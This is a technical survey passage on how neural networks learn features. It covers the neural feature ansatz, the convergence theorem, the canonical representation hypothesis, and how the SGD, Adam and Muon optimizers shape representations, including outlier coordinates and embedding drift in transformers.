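Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the two sides of the ansatz match closely in real networks. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile, the correlation between the two sides for the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. On 121 tabular datasets, networks with five hidden layers had median correlations above 0.85. In the tabular experiment, however, they initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing the Gram matrix, so they tested the change in the weights, which favors the ansatz.

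The match can show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but both of its matrices emphasized the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

### Why would weights match gradients?

By the chain rule, $\nabla_h f = W^\top\nabla_z f$. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, used this to rewrite the AGOP as

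$$W^\top K\,W,$$

where $K$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to $z$. Both sides of the ansatz thus contain $W$, so some correlation is unavoidable. If $K$ is the identity matrix, the match is perfect for any weights, even random ones.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested how much of the correlation is automatic by training a network on a target that depended on only five input features. The correlation was 0.93, and it fell to 0.53 when they kept the eigenvalues of $K$ but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. So training had aligned the weights with $K$, but more than half of the correlation would have existed without that alignment.

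Backpropagation may explain how the alignment arises. For a network with one output, each example changes $W$ by a multiple of $\nabla_z f\,h^\top$. $K$ is an average over the same vectors $\nabla_z f$, so the weight changes tend to point in the directions where $K$ is largest. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the weight changes alone satisfied the ansatz closely from early in training, even when large initial weights hid the effect in the full weight matrix. Their proofs cover only the start of training and particular kinds of high-dimensional data.

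The original proofs also cover only special cases. In the simplest, only the first layer is trained, starting from zero, on one example $x$. Every update is then an outer product with $x$, so $W = vx^\top$ for some vector $v$, and both sides of the ansatz are proportional to $xx^\top$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved a theorem for deep ReLU networks, but it assumes random, infinitely wide later layers and allows any first-layer weights. It therefore holds for untrained weights too, so it can't explain what training does.

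*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the first layer of a deep linear network satisfies the ansatz exactly under gradient flow if the layers start balanced. The exponent is $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of weight matrices. Balanced layers contribute equally to a mode's total strength $u$, so the mode's strength is $u^{2/L}$ in the first layer's Gram matrix and $u^2$ in the AGOP. By the same argument, later layers need larger exponents because fewer matrices follow them. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance over time, but Tansley and colleagues found that this takes longer in deeper networks.

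### Exceptions

Tansley and colleagues also gave a nonlinear counterexample. The target is $\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden ReLU units and no added constants can represent this in essentially only one way, with one unit per feature. If both units have incoming weights of 1, the two matrices are

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

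The AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal entries because both units are active for a quarter of the inputs. No power of it is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails.

But this failure would barely lower the usual scores. With $\alpha = ½$, the cosine similarity is 0.97, and the Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1 because it ignores a constant added to every entry. The network with the useless extra unit has a cosine similarity of 0.95. So a high score can occur despite real differences between the matrices, at least when they are small.

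In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed a case where even the cosine similarity score was below 0.068. Their target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and nearly every training input is $(1,1,0,0)$. At that input, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But to fit the few other inputs, the network must also learn the much larger term $x_3x_4$, which takes larger weights. The dataset is extreme, but the problem is general, because the AGOP depends on how often each kind of input occurs, while the weights also have to handle rare ones.

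### A condition that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative that needs no guess. When training with weight decay $\lambda$ has converged, the average update is zero. In the notation of the first section, with $\delta$ for the error signal at $z$,

$$\mathbb E[\delta h^\top] = -\lambda W.$$

Multiplying by $W^\top$ on the left gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E[q\,h^\top], \qquad q = W^\top\delta,$$

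where $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. They call this the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT. It has no adjustable exponent, and it applies to any weight matrix that multiplies a layer's activity. In the counterexample above, its cosine similarity with the Gram matrix was 0.994. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the Gram matrices better than the ansatz did.

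But the right-hand side uses the errors that remain after training, which one can't know without first training the network or solving its equations. For example, a balanced linear network with one mode of strength 3 and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.01$ stops at strength 2.99. The remaining error of 0.01, divided by $\lambda$, gives the right-hand side the correct size. The formula also doesn't apply without weight decay.

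### The canonical representation hypothesis

The ansatz relates weights to gradients. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, added the activations themselves. Their canonical representation hypothesis is that three matrices become proportional on each side of a layer:

$$\text{input side:}\quad \mathbb E[hh^\top]\;\propto\;\mathbb E[qq^\top]\;\propto\;W^\top W,$$

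$$\text{output side:}\quad \mathbb E[zz^\top]\;\propto\;\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]\;\propto\;WW^\top.$$

Each line contains three pairwise relations, six in total. If all six hold exactly, every direction the layer uses has the same strength, and the layer only rotates its input. Ziyin and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to neural collapse for the last layer of a perfectly trained classifier, under one further assumption about the errors.

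Their argument starts with one step of SGD. A step on one example changes that example's $z$ by $-\eta\,(\|h\|^2\delta+\lambda z)$. If $\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ has stopped changing, the effects of such steps must cancel on average. Treating $\|h\|^2$ as a constant $c$ and using the convergence condition above gives

$$2c\lambda\,WW^\top + \eta c^2\,\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top] = 2\lambda\,\mathbb E[zz^\top].$$

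The second term comes from gradient noise, which spreads out the activations. Noise similarly adds a penalty to the entropic loss. The right-hand side comes from weight decay, which shrinks the activations.

This equation links the three output-side matrices but doesn't make them proportional. Ziyin and colleagues get proportionality by also assuming that the average of $WW^\top$ stays constant. When the average update is zero, this assumption requires every individual update to be zero. They acknowledge that SGD rarely achieves this and consider that the main reason the relations break. With one example per step, zero updates would force $W$ to have rank one, since every example's gradient is an outer product. The derivation also leaves out how a step on one example changes the representations of others. I therefore think it describes a plausible mechanism, but I would judge the hypothesis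 mainly by the experiments.

Those experiments covered several architectures:

| Network | What Ziyin and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 | All six relations in the last two layers, with correlations above 0.7 early in training |
| ResNet-18 trained without labels | Activations matched gradients well in fully connected layers, less well in convolutional ones |
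| Six-layer transformer trained on web text | Activations matched gradients better than they matched their own initial geometry |
| Fully connected networks | Larger weight decay always improved the match, and later layers usually matched better |

Ziyin and colleagues scaled all activations and gradients to the same length and subtracted their averages, because the effects were strongest that way in pilot experiments. In the fully connected networks, larger batches improved the match in later layers but worsened it in earlier ones.

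### Power laws where the relations break

If one relation holds on each side of a layer, the remaining matrices follow power laws. Suppose that $\mathbb E[hh^\top]\propto W^\top W$ on the input side and $\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]\propto WW^\top$ on the output side. Since $z = Wh$,

$$\mathbb E[zz^\top] = W\,\mathbb E[hh^\top]\,W^\top \;\propto\; (WW^\top)^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]^2.$$

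A direction with twice the gradient variance then has four times the activation variance. Other pairs of relations give other exponents, which Ziyin and colleagues proved must lie between −1 and 3. In the transformer, they found three of them:

| Input side | Output side | Exponent | Transformer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations match gradients | Gradients match weights | 3 | First |
| Activations match weights | Gradients match weights | 2 | Second |
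| Any relation | Activations match gradients | 1 | All later layers |

The whole-number exponents found in a real transformer are striking, but the theory allows many combinations, and one has to measure a layer to learn which applies. Ziyin and colleagues do not establish what determines a layer's group.

### How the two rules are connected

The ansatz uses gradients of the output, while the hypothesis uses gradients of the loss. The two agree when the errors are equally large in all output directions and unrelated to the gradients of the output. Ziyin and colleagues prefer gradients of the loss because they stay the same when one rescales a network's outputs and undoes the change inside the loss, whereas the AGOP changes.

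The two-mode linear network from the second section shows how the rules fit together. With a little weight decay, its first layer ends with these ratios between the strong and weak modes:

| | Activations | Weights | Loss gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input side | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 9 : 1 |
| Output side | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 |

All three output-side relations hold, and none of the input-side ones do. The ansatz holds with an exponent of ½, since the square root of 9 is 3. This network reaches these ratios under gradient flow, so alignment doesn't always require gradient noise.

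The two kinds of gradient give different predictions for the identity network from the previous section. The network's output is equally sensitive to both directions, so its AGOP is the identity matrix, and the ansatz predicts equal weights for any exponent. But with noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the Gram matrix of the effective first layer has entries of 1.26 and 0.63, a ratio of 2 : 1. The variances of the loss gradients have a ratio of 4 : 1, and its square root gives the correct 2 : 1. The noise in the targets shaped this layer, and only the loss gradients contain that noise.

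### Which features, and when?

These rules explain little about the timing of learning. In the balanced two-mode network, the ansatz holds exactly at every moment, even before the network has learned anything, so it can't explain why the network learns the strong mode first. By contrast, in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, FACT correlated poorly with the Gram matrices for most of training, and the correlation rose sharply near the end.

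The ansatz is better at predicting which features a network learns, at least in the first layer. Once a network has learned its target well, its AGOP with respect to the input approximates the target function's AGOP, which doesn't depend on the network. If the target is known, the ansatz can therefore be used to predict the first layer's Gram matrix up to scale. In deeper layers, the gradients depend on the network's own hidden activity and later weights, so the AGOP and the Gram matrix are both unknown.

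Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the AGOP is the mechanism of feature learning. As evidence, they built a recursive feature machine, which learns features without backpropagation. It fits a kernel method, computes the AGOP of the fitted model, uses that matrix to reweight the input features, and repeats. The reweighting raised average accuracy on the 121 tables from 83.76% to 85.37%. *Emergence in non-neural models* showed that such a machine can also grok modular arithmetic.

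This shows that the AGOP is sufficient to find useful features, but not that neural networks find them the same way. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with a matrix based on FACT and got nearly the same average accuracy on 120 of the tables (85.22% against 85.10%). Their version also grokked modular addition, using different feature matrices. At least two update rules work, so we can't tell from good performance which one a network resembles.

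*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the AGOP does not determine the weights. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns a linear function that depends on a single input direction. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many sets of weights fit this function perfectly, and in many of them no unit points along that direction. All of these solutions have the same AGOP because they compute the same function. SGD without weight decay would stay at any of them, since the error is zero on every example.

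Tsikouras and colleagues proved that SGD from sufficiently small initial weights turns every hidden unit toward the target direction or its exact opposite. While the output is still tiny, the target's contribution to each unit's update lies along this line, and its size doesn't depend on where the unit currently points. The units align first and grow afterwards. The resulting weights satisfy the ansatz, but proving that SGD reaches them required analyzing the training path.

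Even then, the ansatz doesn't determine how much each unit contributes, because every division of the work among aligned units gives the same Gram matrix up to scale. The starting weights decide this. Among units with the same output sign, a unit's share is proportional to

$$\big(|a_j| + s_j\,\theta\cdot w_j\big)^2,$$

where $a_j$ and $w_j$ are its initial outgoing and incoming weights, $s_j$ is the sign of $a_j$, and $\theta$ is the target direction. In 20 runs at each of three widths, the logarithms of the predicted and final shares had a correlation of at least 0.948. The proof covers only linear targets, normally distributed inputs and small initial weights.

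## How does the choice of optimizer change what is learned?

Most of the theory so far assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, apart from weight decay, but developers rarely train language models that way. Adam has been the default optimizer for years, and a newer one, Muon, has replaced it in some large models. Both use the gradients that backpropagation computes, but they change the relative sizes of different parts of the gradient before updating the weights.

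### Three ways to use a gradient

Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix. Adam keeps a running average $M$ of $G$ and a running average $N$ of the squares of its entries. Muon keeps only $M$, and uses its singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. Without weight decay, the three rules are

$$\text{SGD:}\quad W \leftarrow W-\eta\,G$$

$$\text{Adam:}\quad W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{N}+\epsilon}$$

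$$\text{Muon:}\quad W \leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

Adam applies the square root and division to each entry separately, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. Muon leaves out $\Sigma$, so every direction in its step has strength 1. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation, so the strengths are only roughly equal.

The three rules can give very different steps for the same gradient. Take

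$$G = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one direction of strength 3 and another of strength 1. On the first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so only the signs remain. The last column shows what happens if one rotates the input and output axes by 45 degrees, which turns $G$ into a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal.

| | First step, divided by $-\eta$ | Strengths of its two directions | Strengths with rotated axes |
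|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Adam | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

SGD keeps the relative sizes of the two directions, and Muon makes them equal. Adam loses the weak direction completely in one coordinate system and makes the two directions equal in the other.

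Muon depends on how the weights are arranged in a matrix, though not on rotations. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Muse* that reshaping a layer's weights into a matrix with different dimensions changes Muon's step, whereas gradient descent still gives each weight the same update. In language models with 130 and 600 million weights, a nearly square reshaping worked about as well as the natural layout. Long, thin matrices worked worse because they have fewer singular directions for Muon to equalize.

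### Strong and weak modes together

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient flow with an idealized Muon that has no momentum and takes very small steps. Their theory for linear networks, which they largely credit to Vasudeva and colleagues, uses the same setting as the two-mode example in the second section. There, a mode's strength in each layer grew at a rate proportional to its strength in the other layer and to the remaining error. With idealized Muon, both factors disappear:

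$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{db}{dt} = 1 \quad\text{until } ab = s.$$

If the mode starts with strength $u_0$, its learned strength is therefore $(\sqrt{u_0}+t)^2$ until it reaches $s$. All modes grow together, and the weakest finishes first. The table repeats the earlier example, with modes of strength 3 and 1 that both start at 0.01.

| | Gradient flow | Idealized Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mode half learned | 0.95 | 1.12 |
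| Weak mode half learned | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| Gap between these times | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| Gap if both modes start at 0.0001 | 2.89 | 0.52 |
| Lowest effective rank before the weak mode is half learned | About 1.6 | 2.00 |
| Final effective rank | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The order in which the modes are learned can be compared between the two columns, but the times can't, because their units aren't comparable. Muon avoids the long plateaus of gradient flow, so it also avoids the period in which the network represents only the strong mode. Dragutinović and colleagues call the sequential learning under gradient flow a simplicity bias, because the network reaches simpler solutions before the full one.

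Both optimizers reach the same hidden geometry in this example only because they start from balanced weights. In a two-weight network, gradient flow conserves $w_2^2-w_1^2$, while idealized Muon conserves $w_2-w_1$. Network B from the first section, which starts at $(0.1, 2.5)$, therefore ends with a hidden activity of 0.36 under Muon and 0.40 under gradient flow.

Muon's finite steps stay the same size even when the gradient is tiny, so once a network has learned a mode, a little noise in that direction causes a full-sized step. In Dragutinović and colleagues' simulations, the mode's learned strength kept oscillating around its target, even with momentum.

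### A digit and a pixel

To test whether this holds in nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with one bright pixel added to each image. The pixel's position depended on the label, so the network could classify an image by either the digit or the pixel. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

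The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon. With Muon, accuracy on images without the pixel fell behind earlier. On the conflicting images, the SGD network eventually followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training with SGD for ten times as long didn't reverse its result.

Linear probes on the last hidden layer decoded the digit and the pixel perfectly in both networks. The optimizer had therefore changed how strongly the output relied on each cue, not which cues the layer contained.

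A cue like the pixel is called spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. Earlier papers had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse at handling such cues, which fits only the bright-pixel result. A possible explanation from the linear theory is that SGD learns the dominant feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel, while Muon learns both together in either case.

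The same crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each optimizer, but they list a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and none for SGD, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the update rule. Peak accuracy also overstates how well both optimizers do, because finding the peak requires test images without the spurious cue.

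Learning everything at once can also stop a network from finding structure that tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven input codes and had to produce the same four vectors through seven output layers. Every combination of input code and output layer passed through the same hidden layer, but training covered only 14 of the 49. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the one trained with the simplified Muon learned the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest.

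Under gradient descent, a solution that works for many combinations receives gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than separate solutions. Muon's equalization removes that advantage. The hidden layer trained with SGD had an approximate rank of 4, which is all the task needs, while the one trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

A test on transformers was less convincing. The networks learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Those trained with SGD then generalized to steps of −2, but those trained with Muon or Adam didn't. The SGD networks also failed when Dragutinović and colleagues introduced any of three features that real language models have: cross-entropy loss, layer normalization (which rescales a layer's activity for each token), and the hidden layers that transformers normally have between attention layers.

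### Evidence that Muon learns better features

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and an image transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. They tested the image networks on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and the language models on text with typing errors. To test transfer, they froze the image networks and trained linear classifiers on their last hidden layer for four new tasks.

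The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The effective ranks are computed from squared singular values and averaged over 12 layers.

| | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
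| ResNet-18, accuracy on car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| ViT-S, effective rank | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, effective rank | 11.1 | – | 16.0 |

Muon had the highest average in all eight combinations of image network and new task, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. Language models first trained with Muon also had lower perplexity after all the models were trained further with Adam on three instruction datasets.

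Ruan and colleagues tuned the optimizers carefully, trying 15 learning rates per optimizer for ResNet-18 and 18 for the language models. For ViT-S, they also varied weight decay. They selected settings by performance on clean data and repeated most experiments with three random starts, but used only one for the larger GPT-2. They report no SGD results for the language models because SGD doesn't train them effectively.

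However, these experiments gave each optimizer the same amount of training instead of stopping at the same loss. Muon usually learns faster, and a network that is better at its original task is often also better on corrupted inputs and new tasks. The results therefore can't show whether Muon learned better features or just made more progress on the original task.

Effective rank also doesn't explain the results very well. In ViT-S, SGD's effective rank was nearly twice Adam's, yet SGD was clearly worse on corrupted images and on car models.

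Their theory does compare the optimizers at equal loss. It uses a linear classifier with $m$ groups of $n$ classes, where each input has a part of strength $a$ that its group shares and a part of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. The important quantity is how strongly the output separates groups relative to classes within a group. For idealized versions of the optimizers, this ratio is

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

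With ten groups of ten classes and $a=b$, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. The effective rank of the outputs is then about 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a maximum of 99. The ratio for gradient descent also starts at 11 but changes during training. For large numbers of groups and classes, Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon has a higher effective rank and a larger margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The comparison with gradient descent holds until the loss becomes extremely small.

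### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies found that Muon uses more directions, and uses them more evenly, but this has different consequences on the data they tested. The theory of Ruan and colleagues assumes that a classifier needs both the group and the class-specific part of each input, so learning them evenly helps. Using many cues may also help with natural photographs, since a network can still recognize an object when noise destroys some of them. In the pixel task, however, one of the cues is misleading, and in the routing task, the extra directions store separate solutions to the same problem.

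The baselines differ too. The title of Ruan and colleagues' paper compares Muon with Adam, while Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with SGD. On corrupted images, Muon beat SGD by only 0.3 percentage points in the convolutional network.

The broader interpretations conflict because Ruan and colleagues treat a high effective rank as a sign of rich, transferable features, but in the routing task it accompanied memorization. Their results support using Muon for ordinary image and text training but don't show that its features are better in general. Neither study tested what happens in a large network when a strong but misleading cue disappears.

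### Adam and the coordinate system

Adam's dependence on coordinates has visible effects in transformers. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to through weight matrices. If one rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in the matrices, the model would compute the same function. So the architecture does not seem to favor individual coordinates, and one would expect information to be spread across them.

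In practice, a few coordinates are often far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a model with 200 million weights. A coordinate system whose axes are special in this way is called a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues measured the outliers with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. To find the cause, they first made layer normalization independent of the coordinates, but the outliers remained. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed as well as before, which counted against rounding errors as the cause. When all layers used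 the same rotation, the outliers moved to the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations, but when each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. This left Adam as the most likely cause, though the researchers called the conclusion provisional.

Later experiments made the case much stronger. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-weight model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference wasn't simply due to worse training.

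In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found an activation kurtosis of about 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which keeps only Adam's average of squared gradients) and 3 with SGD. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages, and it removed the outlier activations without making the model worse. This experiment is the most direct test because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the coordinates in which it takes them.

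The effect also occurs in larger models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using another optimizer instead of Adam, and the usual outliers didn't appear. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers to rescale their activity, and reports much smaller activations after changing the architecture but keeping Adam. So Adam makes outliers likely in standard transformers, but whether they appear also depends on the architecture.

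Adam also trains better in the usual weight coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained worse after a random rotation of all the weights together, though a ResNet was less sensitive. Rotating the weights within each layer separately hurt training less. Elhage and colleagues saw no drop in performance, but they rotated only the activations passing between the residual stream and the layers.

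### Why embeddings drift

Adam treats common and rare tokens differently, which affects a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent those tokens. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) studies models that use the same embeddings at the input and the output. These models compute a score $e_i\cdot h$ for each token $i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $h$ is the last hidden layer's activity, and then convert the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient for $e_i$ is $(p_i-1)h$ if token $i$ is the correct one and $p_i h$ if it is not. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients for all the tokens add up to zero.

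Suppose the correct token is common and has probability 0.5, and two rarer tokens have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. SGD moves their embeddings by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 times $\eta h$, so the average of the three doesn't change. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of its average squared size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average squared size is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If the rare tokens are a quarter as frequent as the common one, their steps double relative to its step. The movements are then in the ratio 0.5 to −0.6 to −0.4, and the average moves in the direction opposite to $h$.

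The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, gives all embeddings the same average squared gradient and uses ordinary Adam for the rest of the model. In a model with 125 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean embedding vector from 82% to 3% of a typical embedding's length. The correlation between the embeddings' similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57, while the loss improved only from 3.03 to 2.97. With less data, the loss sometimes didn't improve.

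### Reading single neurons and directions

Researchers who interpret networks often look for the meaning of a single unit or direction. In the residual stream, a coordinate can stand out because of how Adam scales updates, so its size alone is poor evidence that it represents an important concept. By contrast, ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the hidden units' coordinates special with any optimizer. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) changed the directions along which the activation function acts, and the representations aligned with the new directions.

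*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that outliers generally help models predict common tokens. *S2D* (2026) describes their extreme size as mostly an artifact of optimization. Both can be true, because a model can learn to use a coordinate it would not have needed under another optimizer. Removing an outlier from a trained model may therefore harm it, even though a model trained without outliers works just as well.

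Outliers and shared averages can also distort comparisons between representations. If one of 1,000 coordinates is 100 times as large as the others and the same for every input, it makes up about 91% of the squared length, and unrelated inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. In the model with 125 million weights, the shared average alone would give two otherwise unrelated embeddings a similarity of about 0.67. Subtracting the average removes both effects. If the average is not subtracted, a constant outlier also pushes effective rank toward 1, which could explain some of the gap that Ruan and colleagues found between Adam and Muon.

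## Do findings from small networks hold in language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify images or do arithmetic. Language models differ from these networks in architecture, task, data and length of training. The small networks may even be the unusual ones. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small, handcrafted cases.

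### What changes?

A plain layer multiplies every input by the same matrix. In a transformer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and the amount it takes from each one depends on the activity itself. The score that determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ is

$$h_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices. Only their product matters, as in a linear network with one hidden layer, so weight decay should favor products that use few directions. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, cite a 2024 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues that found low-rank attention layers of this kind.

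Language models also differ in their task and training. An image classifier may have ten classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, some far more common than others. Neural collapse would need almost as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, while the hidden layers typically have only hundreds or thousands. The same text can also continue in several ways, so there is often no single right answer. Developers often train on each piece of text only once and stop while more training would still lower the loss.

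| Earlier result | What it assumes | What language models usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | A few equally common classes, and long training after the fit | A huge, uneven vocabulary and a single pass through the data |
| Falling data separation ratio | One correct class per input | Several plausible next tokens |
| Equal stretching by balanced layers | Matrices that multiply in sequence | Layers that add to a residual stream |
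| Features at Convergence Theorem, L2 minimum | Training that has converged | Training that stops earlier |
| Grokking | Many passes through a small training set | Mostly new text at every step |

The entropic loss may apply better to language models than to image classifiers. If two next tokens are equally likely and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the error signal for either token is +0.5 or −0.5 on every example. The signal averages to zero across examples but is never zero on any one of them, so the gradient noise that selects between solutions persists. However, the fourth-root law assumes plain SGD with a constant learning rate, and language models are rarely trained with either.

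### Do the layers still share the work equally?

In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) looked for a counterpart to their law of data separation. They used linear regression to predict the next token's number in the model's vocabulary from each layer's activity, and recorded the share of variance left unexplained. In a wide range of models, each layer multiplied this share by about the same factor. In Pythia-1B, a public model with saved checkpoints, the pattern became visible after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps.

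I don't find this very convincing evidence of equal division. A token's number is a label, not a quantity, so predicting it well isn't the same as predicting the next token. The effect can also be tiny. In GPT-1, the factor was about 0.993 per layer, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% across its 12 layers. Over such a small range, falling by an equal ratio at each layer looks almost the same as falling by an equal amount. The pattern was noisy in BERT and absent in T5, even when He and Su used the models' own training tasks.

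Other measurements show that layers do different things. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eight fully trained models with 1 to 32 billion weights and divided their layers into three phases. The effective rank of the hidden activity rose through the first phase and then settled. The layers' additions to the residual stream used the most directions in the second phase. In the third phase, the additions became up to ten times larger but used fewer directions in seven of the eight models.

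Comparisons of dimensionality also depend on the text given to the model. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) used distances between nearby points to estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension when both groups contained 25 different words with 400 examples each.

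This is mostly because the prepositions had many more examples per word than the nouns. The estimate used each point's 128 nearest neighbors, and examples of the same word usually sit close together. With 10,000 examples of about 43 prepositions, each word had roughly 230 examples on average, so a point's neighbors could all be the same word in different contexts. With more than 2,600 nouns, each word had fewer than four, so nearly all the neighbors were other words. The first comparison therefore measured variation within words for prepositions and between words for nouns.

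### Following a single training run

Several studies have tracked hidden layers through the saved checkpoints of public models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. The loss fell fairly steadily, but the effective rank of the last layer collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. Intermediate layers followed the same pattern. OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression later in training.

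The early fall and recovery resemble what Billa saw in small transformers. To explain the later compression, Li and colleagues trained a linear model with cross-entropy loss. Its hidden directions grew in proportion to their current strength, much like the modes in the second section. The model separated common classes first, then reused its dominant directions to separate rare ones, which lowered the effective rank. This compression disappeared either when all classes were equally common or when the model had as many dimensions as classes. With squared error, the rank rose and then leveled off.

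Those tests show what causes the pattern in the small model, but Li and colleagues only observed existing training runs for the language models, and they describe their findings as primarily correlational. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on factual questions came later, during the compression.

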